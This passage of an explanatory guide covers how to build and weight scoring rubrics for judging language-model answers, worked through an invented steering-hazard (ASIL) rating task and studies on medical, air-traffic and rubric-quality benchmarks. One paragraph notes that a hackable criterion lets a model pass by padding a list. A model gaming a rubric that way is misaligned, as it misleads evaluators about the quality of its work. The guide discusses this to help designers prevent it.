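A zero also doesn't show how close a response came. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink address this by reporting two scores. They developed their method at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to score laboratory instructions written by a model, such as a plan for genetically modifying a petunia. The main score runs from 0 to 10. Each level includes every requirement of the levels below it, and the scorer stops at the first level the plan fails. Two plans that lack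 the same early component might both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The second score distinguishes them by giving points for each requirement a plan meets, at any level.

### Unequal steps

The numbers on a graded scale are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. On an accuracy scale that counts errors, moving from 1 to 2 might leave a response with two errors instead of three, and an engineer would still have to redo most of the rating. Moving from 3 to 4 removes the last error and might change the rating from ASIL C to ASIL D.

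This matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose one model gets 3 on each of two hazards, while another gets 2 on one and 4 on the other. Both average 3. If a 4 were worth 6 to the engineers who use the responses, the second model would lead by 4 to 3. If a 3 were also worth 5, the first would lead by 5 to 4. All these values keep the levels in the same order, so we can't tell from the scale which model is better. Reporting how many responses reached each level avoids the problem.

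Pencharz and colleagues tried to give their numbers a firmer meaning with a main score meant to reflect the probability that a plan would work if someone followed it. Any plan scoring below 5 lacks something fundamental, and a plan scoring 10 is almost certain to succeed. If those probabilities were right, the steps between scores would be comparable, but the probabilities rest on the judgement of a small group of experts.

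### Anchors for the steering task

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared numerical ranges and reports that model judges agreed with people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. Agreement was also closer on material with objective cues to guide the marks. A designer should not use more levels than they can describe, so the steering rubric below has five, from 0 to 4.

Each level needs its own anchor. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a rubric for Korean essays in which one five-point criterion has anchors only for 5, 3 and 1. Of 1,440 marks given under the whole rubric, 47 fell between printed anchors, and the rubric had no guidance on how to interpret them. Decimals create the same problem. Zhou and colleagues allow them, and one of their published examples has a mark of 4.7 out of 5. It would be hard to write an anchor that distinguishes 4.7 from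 4.6.

This version of the steering task tests complex cases by adding a wet road and the conflicting documents from the earlier example, in which the motor torque in the test report is twice the figure in the specification. The higher figure is the cautious choice until someone resolves the conflict, so the reference answer is still S3, E4, C3 and ASIL D. The model must fill in five labelled fields: the driving situation, the three classes and the ASIL.

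Two of the dimensions need a rule for counting:

- **Accuracy:** An error is a class one step away from the reference, an ASIL that does not follow from the response's own classes, or a wrong calculation. A class two steps away counts as two errors.
- **Reasoning:** A relevant reason concerns injuries for severity, how common the driving situation is for exposure, and the driver's ability to avoid the harm for controllability.

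| Mark | Accuracy | Reasoning | Complex cases | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No errors | Relevant reasons for all three classes; uses both the driver's reaction time and the wet road | Meets the anchor for 3 and explains how the controllability class depends on the torque | All five fields are labelled and valid |
| 3 | One error | Relevant reasons for all three classes; leaves out the reaction time, the wet road or both | Reports the conflict, and uses the higher torque or asks which figure is right | Four fields |
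| 2 | Two errors | Relevant reasons for two classes | Reports the conflict, but uses the lower torque or does not say which it uses | Three fields |
| 1 | Three or more errors | A relevant reason for one class | Uses the higher torque without reporting the conflict | One or two fields |
| 0 | A class or the ASIL is missing | No relevant reasons | Does not report the conflict, and uses the lower torque or neither | No fields |

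A class that appears only in the middle of a sentence counts for accuracy but not for structure. Without this rule, one scorer might treat it as missing under accuracy and another might accept it.

Now consider two invented responses. Response A is a single long paragraph that labels only the driving situation and the ASIL. It gets these marks:

- **Accuracy, 4:** It gives S3, E4, C3 and ASIL D, as in the reference answer, and its calculation is right.
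- **Reasoning, 3:** It explains that the crash could kill, that motorway driving is common, and that the car covers 33 metres in the second a driver might need to react. It never uses the wet road.
- **Complex cases, 3:** It reports that the documents disagree and uses the higher torque, but does not explain how the lower figure would affect controllability.
- **Structure, 1:** Only two of the five fields have labels.

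Response B reads like a finished report. It gives S3, E4, C2 and ASIL C, and gets these marks:

- **Accuracy, 3:** Controllability is one step too low. The ASIL follows correctly from B's own classes, so it is not a second error.
- **Reasoning, 4:** It gives a relevant reason for each class. For controllability, it considers the reaction time and the wet road, then argues that a driver with both hands on the wheel could still hold the car in its lane. The reference answer disagrees, but the accuracy mark already records that.
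- **Complex cases, 4:** It reports the conflict, uses the higher torque and explains that the lower figure would reduce controllability to C1.
- **Structure, 4:** All five fields have labels and valid values.

Simple addition would put B ahead by 15 to 11, even though B is the response with the unsafe rating.

### Splitting one judgement into several

If two engineers each gave A and B a single overall mark, they could easily disagree. An engineer who cares most about the correct rating would put A first, and one who needs a document the database can read might prefer B. They could still agree on all eight marks above.

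*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of disagreement among experts who scored how harmful models' answers to scientific questions were. Three doctoral researchers independently scored answers to 173 questions. They rated each answer from 1 to 4 for how complete and workable it was, from 1 to 4 for how much it added to public knowledge, and then from 1 to 5 overall. Agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.811 and 0.768 for the two separate scores but only 0.568 for the overall score.

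Li and colleagues attribute the gap to experts balancing the two qualities differently when an answer was high on one and low on the other. The order of marking supports this explanation. The experts gave the overall mark last, after studying the answer closely enough to mark both qualities, so a hasty reading is unlikely to have caused the gap. However, the overall scale had an extra level, which may explain some of it.

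A composite score calculated from the separate marks reached an alpha of 0.832. A fixed formula removes disagreement about how to weight the qualities, but the weights may be wrong.

### Common drafting faults

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe nine ways rubrics fail. They developed this list, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The first three faults in the table make marks inconsistent. The others make marks a worse measure of the intended quality, even if every scorer agrees. The steering examples are invented.

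| Fault | Example from a steering rubric | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Justifies the ratings clearly" | "Gives a relevant reason for each class", with "relevant" defined |
| Ungrounded verification | "The distance covered is correct", with no reference value | Add "33 metres in one second, within 1 metre" |
| Non-atomic (compound) criterion | "Gives S3, E4 and C3 with reasons", as one item | Mark each class and each reason separately |
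| Missing criterion | Nothing covers the ASIL | Add "gives the ASIL that follows from its own classes" |
| Rigid criterion | "States the reaction time in milliseconds" | Accept any unit |
| Redundant criteria | "Describes the driving situation" and "explains where the car is driving" | Keep one |
| Hackable criterion | "Lists at least ten driving situations" | Count only distinct situations that could change a class |
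| Misaligned criterion | "Proposes a redesign of the motor" | Delete it, because the task asks for a rating |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Layout counts more than controllability | Change the weights |

Vague adjectives such as "clear", "comprehensive" and "professional" are the easiest fault to spot. Aich and colleagues accept such a word if the rubric defines it with a checklist, a threshold, an example or a decision rule. A designer could keep "clearly justified", for example, if the anchor required a reason for each class and showed one reason that qualifies and one that does not.

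Criteria that reward length are harder to notice because they look objective. Any two scorers can agree on whether a response lists ten driving situations. Aich and colleagues suggest checking whether a poor response could easily get full marks. In one of their examples, a recommendation earns all its points for listing ten advantages and ten disadvantages, with no check for relevance or repetition, so a model could pass by padding the list. A minimum number does less harm if every item must be distinct and relevant to the task.

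Compound criteria measurably affect scores. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined rubrics that physicians wrote for marking models' answers to medical questions. They split each compound criterion into parts, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge mark the same answers again. Whether a score rises or falls after the split depends on the criterion's wording. For example, a three-point steering criterion might list the reaction time, the wet road and the steering column. A response that mentions only the wet road gets three points if the criterion requires "at least one" of these and none if it requires "all" of them. After the split, the response gets one point in both cases.

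The medical scores changed as expected from this arithmetic. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by between 8.2 and 15.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge, and splitting "all" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same, and their overall scores fell by no more than 2.9 points when every compound criterion was split. A manufacturer that only wants to know which model is better might therefore reach the same answer with either version, but the choice of version could determine whether a model close to a pass mark passes. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that "at least one" may be what the physician intended, in which case splitting the criterion would be a mistake.

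Some automatic measures of rubric quality make compound criteria look good. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria in sound rubrics, a measure of average relevance went up, because each merged criterion was relevant to more of the task. A program that wrote rubrics to maximise that measure would learn to produce compound criteria.

Models don't yet find the faults reliably either. Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 540 rubrics, 480 of them with one planted fault. It gave the right verdict 56.7 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the sound rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier identified 75 per cent of the planted faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which a designer with a new rubric doesn't have. Dixit and Hosseini had five model judges look for faults in the medical criteria. They agreed only slightly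 better than chance on some faults (kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 to 0.30), although they agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion (0.74 to 0.88).

A trial marking session can reveal faults that are hard to see on the page. In the petunia task, a model judge rated some plans as likely to work, and human experts marked down more than 70 per cent of a small sample of these. A common reason was that the rubric required each plan to name its vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, and the judge had accepted a generic one. Pencharz and colleagues saw that the rubric could either drop the requirement, if the name doesn't matter, or state that a generic vector fails. The steering anchors probably contain similar gaps. One scorer might accept "in bad weather" as a mention of the wet road and another might not. If two engineers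 mark the same ten responses and compare their reasons, they can settle such cases and add them to the anchors as examples.

### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Writing anchors takes expert time, but leaving the job to a model can make scoring less accurate. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. With rubrics they wrote themselves, seven judges chose correctly between 46.7 and 60.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With human-written rubrics, the same judges chose correctly between 73.4 and 85.3 per cent of the time, and each improved by between 22 and 28 percentage points.

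Generating more criteria did not close the gap with human-written ones. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.4 per cent with only two human-written criteria per task and 85.3 per cent with up to eight, but stayed near 57 per cent however many rubrics it generated itself. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion.

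In one example of what they missed, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic and so favours a response that assumes 3 per cent and calculates a total. In the steering task, a rubric with the same flaw would reward a confident rating based on whichever torque figure the response happened to use.

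The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. A criterion that matches nothing in the human rubric may still be useful. The newest judges date from late 2025 and early 2026, and later models may write better criteria.

Models have a more promising role when experts supply the content of the rubric. Zhou and colleagues started from the official marking standards of mathematical modelling contests for the 43 open-ended problems in their benchmark. A model rearranged each standard into levels for the four abilities, two reviewers with engineering backgrounds checked the result, and first-prize winners from such contests settled disputes. The model did not have to work out what a good solution needs, a task that the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study did badly.

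Most companies have no official standard for marking their own hazard analyses. Maloo starts instead with an expert's notes on each task, including the correct reading of the situation and the mistakes a model is likely to make. At least three models draft criteria from these notes, and Maloo selects and edits the best. Sharma and colleagues didn't let models draft criteria, because people who only review a model's draft may stay too close to it. A safety engineer can reduce that risk by listing the essential points before seeing any draft.

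Maloo also has a test for a finished draft: a response that makes the predicted mistakes should fail the mandatory criteria. The same idea works for graded anchors. Under the anchors above, a response that chooses C3 "because the crash would be fatal" can get 4 for accuracy but no more than 2 for reasoning. If the anchor had read only "gives a reason for each class", the response could have got full marks for reasoning too.

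## Setting the weights by the consequence of an error

Simple addition gives response B the higher score, despite its unsafe rating, because every step on every scale counts equally. Response A loses three marks for three missing field labels, while B loses only one for the wrong controllability class. Designers use weights to correct this kind of imbalance, but a plausible set of weights can still give the unsafe response the higher score.

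### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine marks is the weighted sum:

total = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is the mark on one dimension, rescaled so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1. Each w is the weight of that dimension, and the weights add up to 1. In the steering rubric, rescaling means dividing each mark by 4. Suppose the designer gives accuracy a weight of 0.4, reasoning 0.3, complex cases 0.2 and structure 0.1. The totals are then:

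- **Response A:** 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.80
- **Response B:** 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.90

Accuracy has the largest weight, but B still scores higher than A. B loses 0.10 for its wrong controllability class, while A loses 0.075 for missing labels and another 0.075 for omitting the wet road.

The formula comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a set of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) explains the conditions required for the total to be meaningful.

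One assumption is that the marks form an interval scale, on which equal steps have equal value. Rubric levels are only ranks, so they may not meet this condition. The guide recommends converting performance into value before applying weights. A designer could do this for the steering rubric by deciding that an accuracy mark of 3 is worth 0.4 instead of 0.75, because one error can make a rating unsafe. B's total would then fall to 0.76, below A's 0.80. But the change would also penalize a response that rated the hazard one step too high, which is a less harmful error. To distinguish the two errors, the rubric would need a separate criterion for ratings below the reference.

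The formula also assumes that the value of a better mark on one dimension does not depend on the marks for the others. According to the guide, a practical sign that this assumption fails is an expert who answers "it depends" when asked to compare two criteria. An engineer might well say this about reasoning in the steering task, because a clear argument saves the reviewer time when the rating is right but might persuade the reviewer to accept a rating that is too low.

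Finally, adding scores lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. This is reasonable when someone choosing an office will accept a longer commute for a lower rent, but harder to defend when good layout makes up for an understated hazard. The guide suggests setting minimum levels that every option must reach before scores are added, as a gate does in a rubric.

### Where the numbers come from

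Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they give more influence to topics with more criteria. If a rubric has six criteria for layout and one for controllability, layout counts six times as much.

In many medical rubrics, experts assign points to each criterion. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes OpenAI's HealthBench, where a criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points. Positive points reward helpful content, and negative points penalize misinformation or harmful suggestions. The scorer adds up the points for every criterion that applies to the response, then divides by the total positive points available. Any result below 0 becomes 0.

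Suppose a steering rubric has 20 positive points and a criterion worth −8 for inventing a test result. A response that earns all 20 points but invents a result scores 12 out of 20, or 0.60. If the designer later adds another 20 positive points and the response earns those too, it scores 32 out of 40, or 0.80. The invented result now lowers the score by 0.20 instead of 0.40, although the penalty is still −8 points. Designers who use this scheme should recheck the penalties whenever they add criteria.

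Points are easier to assign consistently if each range has a defined meaning. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about pancreatic cancer, tells its rubric writers to allocate up to 10 points by clinical and informational importance, and allows deductions of up to 10. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) is more specific, reserving −10 to −8 for potentially life-threatening errors, such as the wrong medication. A model writes those rubrics, so the points still depend on whether it correctly identifies which errors are life-threatening. The 10-point limit also means that, if the smallest deduction is one point, a fatal error can count for no more than ten small ones.

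Another method is to compare criteria two at a time. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model judges which criterion in each pair is more important, and software checks for inconsistent answers, revises them and converts the comparisons into weights. Rubrics with these weights agreed with people's preferences more often than equally weighted ones, by up to 5.79 per cent. Ten criteria require 45 comparisons, and 30 require 435. *Not All Criteria Matter* also warns that a model may lack the knowledge to weight criteria in a specialist field such as healthcare, and suggests using experts' comparisons. The same caution applies to hazard analysis.

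Asking experts how important each criterion is isn't enough to set the weights, because their answers leave out how much the scores on each criterion can vary. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, illustrates this with a family choosing a car. The family would call safety very important, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety can't help them choose and should have a low weight. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing about the evaluation of system designs, say that many analysts make the mistake of basing weights on importance alone.

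Swing weighting avoids this by asking about the gap between the worst and best levels. For the steering rubric, it would work as follows:

1. The engineers imagine a response with a mark of 0 on every dimension.
2. They decide which dimension they would most want to raise from 0 to 4, and give that swing a rating of 100. Suppose they choose accuracy.
3. They rate the other swings against it, for example 50 for reasoning, 40 for complex cases and 10 for structure.
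4. They divide each rating by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05.

A now scores 0.85 and B 0.875, so B still wins narrowly. The engineers rated the whole swing in accuracy from 0 to 4, and the formula divides its value equally among the four steps. But the engineers might consider the last step, from ASIL C to ASIL D, worth much more than a quarter of the swing.

If the engineers define the swing by the best and worst responses in front of them, as in the car example, they will give accuracy little weight whenever all the models rate the hazard correctly. That is sensible for choosing among those models, but dangerous if they later use the rubric to score other models, one of which may get the rating wrong. A rubric meant for reuse should therefore have fixed endpoints, such as the written anchors for 0 and 4.

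### When equal weights do nearly as well

Setting weights carefully may be unnecessary. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a few measurements. One example predicted faculty's later ratings of graduate students from the students' test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their college. The admissions committee's judgement had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings. Weights fitted to past students by regression reached 0.38 on new ones, and equal weights reached 0.48. Across five such comparisons, equal weights beat the human judges every time, and they beat fitted weights in three of the four comparisons that tested fitted weights on new cases.

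Dawes explains the result by a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same totals. For example, if two uncorrelated measurements are on the same scale, a total that counts the first one twice has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that counts the second one twice. Fitted weights also need at least 15 to 20 cases per measurement before they beat equal weights. Few rubric designers have any cases in which they know both the marks and the later consequences.

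In Dawes's account, experts still contribute a great deal by choosing the measurements and knowing whether a high value on each is good or bad, but they combine the measurements badly. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and gave an overall rating of severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features did. This supports marking each criterion separately and combining the marks by a fixed rule, even if the weights are crude.

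The argument's most important limit concerns options that involve a trade-off. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that a decision is difficult only when no option is best on everything. Once the clearly inferior options are removed, the rest tend to be strong on one quality and weak on another, so the qualities are negatively correlated. McClelland gives an example with two qualities whose right weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the qualities are unrelated, totals based on equal weights have a correlation of 0.89 with the right totals and account for about 80 per cent of their variation. If the qualities have a correlation of −0.93, equal weights account for only 12.4 per cent. With that correlation, ignoring the less important quality works better than equal weights whenever the other deserves a weight above 0.58. Stillwell and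 Edwards, in research for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, also found that results become sensitive to the weights after inferior options are removed.

Dawes gives an example of this kind. Officials in Denver had to choose a new police bullet and could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Researchers settled the political dispute by giving the three qualities equal weights, which led to a bullet that all sides accepted. But McClelland reports a correlation of −0.98 between stopping power and avoiding injury or death. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, and that any weights would have led to one of the eight. Different weights could still have led to a different bullet among them. The choice between Responses A and B also depends on the weights,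 because A is better on accuracy and B is better on everything else.

Dawes also considers the objection that correlations ignore how serious different mistakes are. He replies that most social decisions involve picking the best of several options, so ranking them well is enough. Ranking may be adequate for choosing which of two models to buy, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether the better model is safe enough to use, because even the top-ranked model may make an unacceptable error. If one rare error causes most of the harm, a score can rank nearly every response correctly and still misrank the few that contain that error.

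### Weights from air traffic controllers

Two studies from 2026 take their weights from people who know the consequences of each error. In both, a language model has to extract from the transcript of a radio instruction an action, such as a climb, and several fields, such as the callsign that identifies the aircraft.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* asked five licensed tower controllers from Beijing Capital Airport to rate how much it would affect safety if a model missed or misread each type of field, then averaged the ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues later surveyed 40 controllers, 30 in China, five in Singapore and five in India, who rated the severity of such errors from 0 to 10. The researchers divided each field's average by the highest average, then grouped the results into a few round weights to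 avoid reading too much into small differences.

| Field | Average severity from the 40 controllers | Weight in the later study | Weight in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.0 | not used |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.8 | not used |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Waypoint | 6.65 | 0.8 | not used |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
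| Radio frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 | not used |
| Name of the control unit | not rated | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The two sets of weights are similar except for conditions, such as "after passing RIVER", which count nearly twice as much in the earlier study. This may be because the earlier study used ground traffic at Singapore Changi Airport, where a condition can keep a taxiing aircraft off an active runway, while many conditions in the later study concern when to start a climb or a turn. The 40 controllers also disagreed more about conditions than about any other field. Weights for one job may therefore be wrong for a similar one.

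The severity ratings also depend on how the question is worded. When Chang and colleagues asked about specific mistakes instead of types of field, the controllers gave a wrong heading an average severity of 8.20 and a wrong callsign 7.20, reversing the order in the table. The final weights use the answers about types of field. Without rounding, the weight for speed would have been about 0.29.

To test the scores, Chang and colleagues had five controllers rate each of the 200 model outputs, which varied in difficulty. The controllers saw the original instruction, the reference answer and the model's output, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the output preserved the instruction's operational meaning. Chang and colleagues compared the average ratings with the standard score (NER-F1), the consequence-based score (AR-Geo) and two other scores. In a separate test, controllers chose the safer of two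 outputs, one of which matched more of the reference wording but lost something critical.

| Score | How it works | Correlation with the ratings | Agreement with the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER-F1 | The standard F1 score, which counts all fields equally | 0.44 | 41% |
| rNER-F1 | Apparently the same, but with fields weighted by risk | 0.53 | 58% |
| AR-Lin | A weighted sum of the fields that each action needs, or zero if the model missed the action | 0.59 | 64% |
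| AR-Geo | Uses the same fields and weights as AR-Lin, but multiplies instead of adding | 0.68 | 76% |

Missing one field lowers a model's score more under AR-Geo than under AR-Lin. For example, an instruction might tell an aircraft to turn to a heading of 240 degrees and contact the tower on a given frequency. The weights are 1.0 for the callsign, 0.8 for the heading, 0.4 for the frequency and 0.2 for the control unit, for a total of 2.4. If a model misses only the heading, AR-Lin is 1.6 ÷ 2.4, or 0.67. AR-Geo is a weighted geometric mean. It counts a correct field as 1 and a missed field as 0.00001, raises each value to the power of that field's share of the total weight, and multiplies the results. The heading has a third of the weight, so the score is the cube root of 0.00001, or about 0.02. Missing only the frequency gives 0.83 under AR-Lin and about 0.15 under AR-Geo.

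Chang and colleagues report that using other values for the tiny constant does not change their results, but the constant greatly affects the score of a single output. If it were 0.001, the missed frequency would score 0.32 instead of 0.15. The constant is in effect an additional severity setting, which controllers did not choose.

The correlations are good evidence that risk weights help, but the weights account for only part of the gain. Linking fields to actions and multiplying instead of adding each seem to contribute about as much. With 200 outputs, each correlation has a margin of error of up to about 0.1, so the smaller gaps are less certain. The paired choices were designed to be hard for NER-F1, because the output with the critical loss was supposed to score higher on it. If that was true of every pair, the 41 per cent agreement means that controllers picked the output with the critical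 loss about two times in five, so they evidently did not always treat such a loss as decisive. Both the weights and the ratings come from controllers' opinions, so the results show that the scores match professional judgement, but not that they predict accidents.

Models that did well on the ordinary score often did much worse on the others. These are some of the results on 500 instructions, for models working without examples:

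| Model | NER-F1 | AR-Lin | AR-Geo | Instructions with everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtakes GPT-5.1 under both action-based scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overtakes GPT-4o-mini. All five models do at least as well under AR-Lin as under NER-F1, so weighting the fields alone did not expose the weakness. The large drop occurs under AR-Geo, where correct minor fields can't make up for a missing major one.

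That drop somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the models often put a phrase such as "turn left heading two eight zero" in one field instead of splitting it into an action and a value. The scoring counts this as a missed heading, although a person reading the output could still see the number. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of 93 instructions with a numerical heading. Adding rules and worked examples to the prompt raised the average share of correctly labelled headings across four models from 21 to 77 per cent. The fields with the highest weights need the most careful matching rules, because a matching error there triggers the largest penalty.

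The earlier study found a similar pattern among 11 models. Gemini 3 Pro had an ordinary F1 score of 0.86, but its Risk Score was 0.69 and it got every critical field right in only 26 per cent of instructions. DeepSeek's chat model scored 0.78, 0.40 and 9 per cent on the same measures. The Risk Score is a weighted sum of the critical fields, multiplied by a penalty if the model gets the action wrong. The penalty reduces the score to zero for a high-risk action, such as an order to hold position, but only by a fifth for a greeting.

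Here too, the weights alone had little effect, lowering the F1 score by less than 0.03 for every model. One reason is that a field's influence on the total depends on how often it occurs as well as on its weight. Runways made up only 68 of the 4,779 labelled fields, so they carried less than 2 per cent of the total weight despite a weight of 0.95 each. Several models recognised fewer than one runway in five, which would barely change a total across all fields but would be clear if runway errors were reported separately.

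### Testing the ranking under other weights

No method produces a single correct set of weights, so evaluators should test a ranking under other sets that a reasonable expert might defend. In a worked example from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5 with weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, the first option trails by 82.5 to 83.

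Published rankings of models have mostly held up better than this:

- Chang and colleagues replaced their expert weights with equal ones, then raised and lowered the weights of the most critical fields by 20 per cent. The AR-Geo ranking of eight models stayed the same each time.
- *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, tried equal weights and then tripled the weight of one category at a time. No model moved by more than one place. The only swap when it tripled a category was between two models with average scores of 53.6 and 53.2 per cent.
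- *MedEvoEval* (2026), which tests AI agents acting as doctors, tried all 66 combinations of three weights in steps of 0.1. The order of four models held in 60 of them.
- *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a benchmark on plant disease, tried three other sets of weights. The set that put the most weight on safety changed the ranking most, though the change was still modest.

These results fit Dawes's argument. A more capable model tends to get better marks on most criteria, so it stays ahead when the weights change. The weights matter more when two models are close or have different strengths, and when someone has to decide about individual responses.

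In the steering example, A is one step ahead on accuracy, one step behind on both reasoning and complex cases, and three steps behind on structure. A wins only if the weight of accuracy is greater than the weight of reasoning, plus that of complex cases, plus three times that of structure. Because the weights add up to 1, accuracy must weigh more than 0.5 plus the weight of structure. With structure held at 0.1, accuracy must weigh more than 0.6.

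| Weights for accuracy, reasoning, complex cases and structure | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Equal: 0.25 each | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Swing weights: 0.5, 0.25, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy first: 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Before seeing any scores, the designer should agree on the range of weights to test, ideally with both the engineers who review the ratings and the people who will use them. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the weights until the preferred model wins. If two models change order within the agreed range, the designer should report that the rubric doesn't reliably rank one above the other.

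But a ranking can be stable and still favour an unsafe response. Trying every combination of the four steering weights in steps of 0.1, as *MedEvoEval* did with three weights, gives 286 sets. B wins in 252 of them, A wins in 22 and the other 12 are ties. If every dimension must have a weight of at least 0.1, A wins in only one of the 84 remaining sets, the one in the last row of the table. B's lead is about as stable as the published rankings, even though B understates the hazard. Weights that put A clearly ahead would leave reasoning, complex cases and structure with little influence on the score. A gate for ratings below the reference would reject B, and the weights could then be used to compare the responses that pass.

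## Combining the scores without hiding a dangerous error

The weighted sum gives 0.90 to response B, which understates the steering hazard, and only 0.80 to response A, which rates it correctly. A designer can limit how much good marks offset a dangerous error by multiplying the marks instead of adding them, capping the score of any response with a specified fault, or failing such a response outright.

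### Four rules and two responses

A weighted geometric mean raises each rescaled mark to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

With the original weights for accuracy, reasoning, complex cases and structure, in that order, the totals are:

- **Response A:** 1^0.4 × 0.75^0.3 × 0.75^0.2 × 0.25^0.1 = 0.75
- **Response B:** 0.75^0.4 × 1^0.3 × 1^0.2 × 1^0.1 = 0.89

The geometric mean widens B's lead from 0.10 to 0.14, because multiplication penalizes low marks more heavily than addition does and the lowest mark here is A's 0.25 for structure. B's dangerous error lowers its mark by only one step out of four. Even with two accuracy errors, B would stay just ahead, at 0.758 to 0.754. The geometric mean worked better in the air traffic study because each field there was either right or missing, so a missed runway counted as almost zero.

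A geometric mean can also be too harsh. If A had labelled none of its fields, its structure mark would be 0, which would make its total 0 even though its hazard rating is correct.

Engineers have had similar trouble with multiplied scores in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing and ranking the ways a product or process can fail. They traditionally rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplied the three ratings. The trade magazine Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure rated 10, 8 and 3 with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. The old method did require attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. A newer manual from the US and German car industries replaces the multiplied score with a priority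 table that gives severity the most influence. SAE International (2021) added an action priority method to its own standard.

A cap applies to a named fault rather than to low marks in general. If a response that understates the ASIL can't score more than 0.60, B falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and A leads. With a cap of 0.85, B would still lead. Even at 0.60, B beats a response that gives a correct rating and one relevant reason, doesn't mention the conflicting documents, gets half marks for structure and scores 0.525. With these weights, a response without accuracy errors can score as little as 0.40, so only a cap below 0.40 would put every understated rating behind every correct one.

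A gate might require that the ASIL be no lower than the reference. A passes and keeps its score of 0.80, while B fails, and high scores on other criteria can't make up for that.

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Weighted sum, capped at 0.60 if the ASIL is too low | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum, with a gate if the ASIL is too low | 0.80 | Rejected |

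A gate that fails only a rating of QM would let B through. In SAFARI, the car hazard benchmark by Wu and colleagues, models gave QM to 10.8 per cent of the hazards that engineers had rated ASIL C, and to 39.2 per cent when the models wrote out their reasoning. A QM gate would catch those errors but miss an ASIL C hazard rated A or B. Neither gate penalizes overstated ratings, such as the SAFARI example in which a model gave ASIL D instead of B, but the accuracy mark does.

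### Using several rules together

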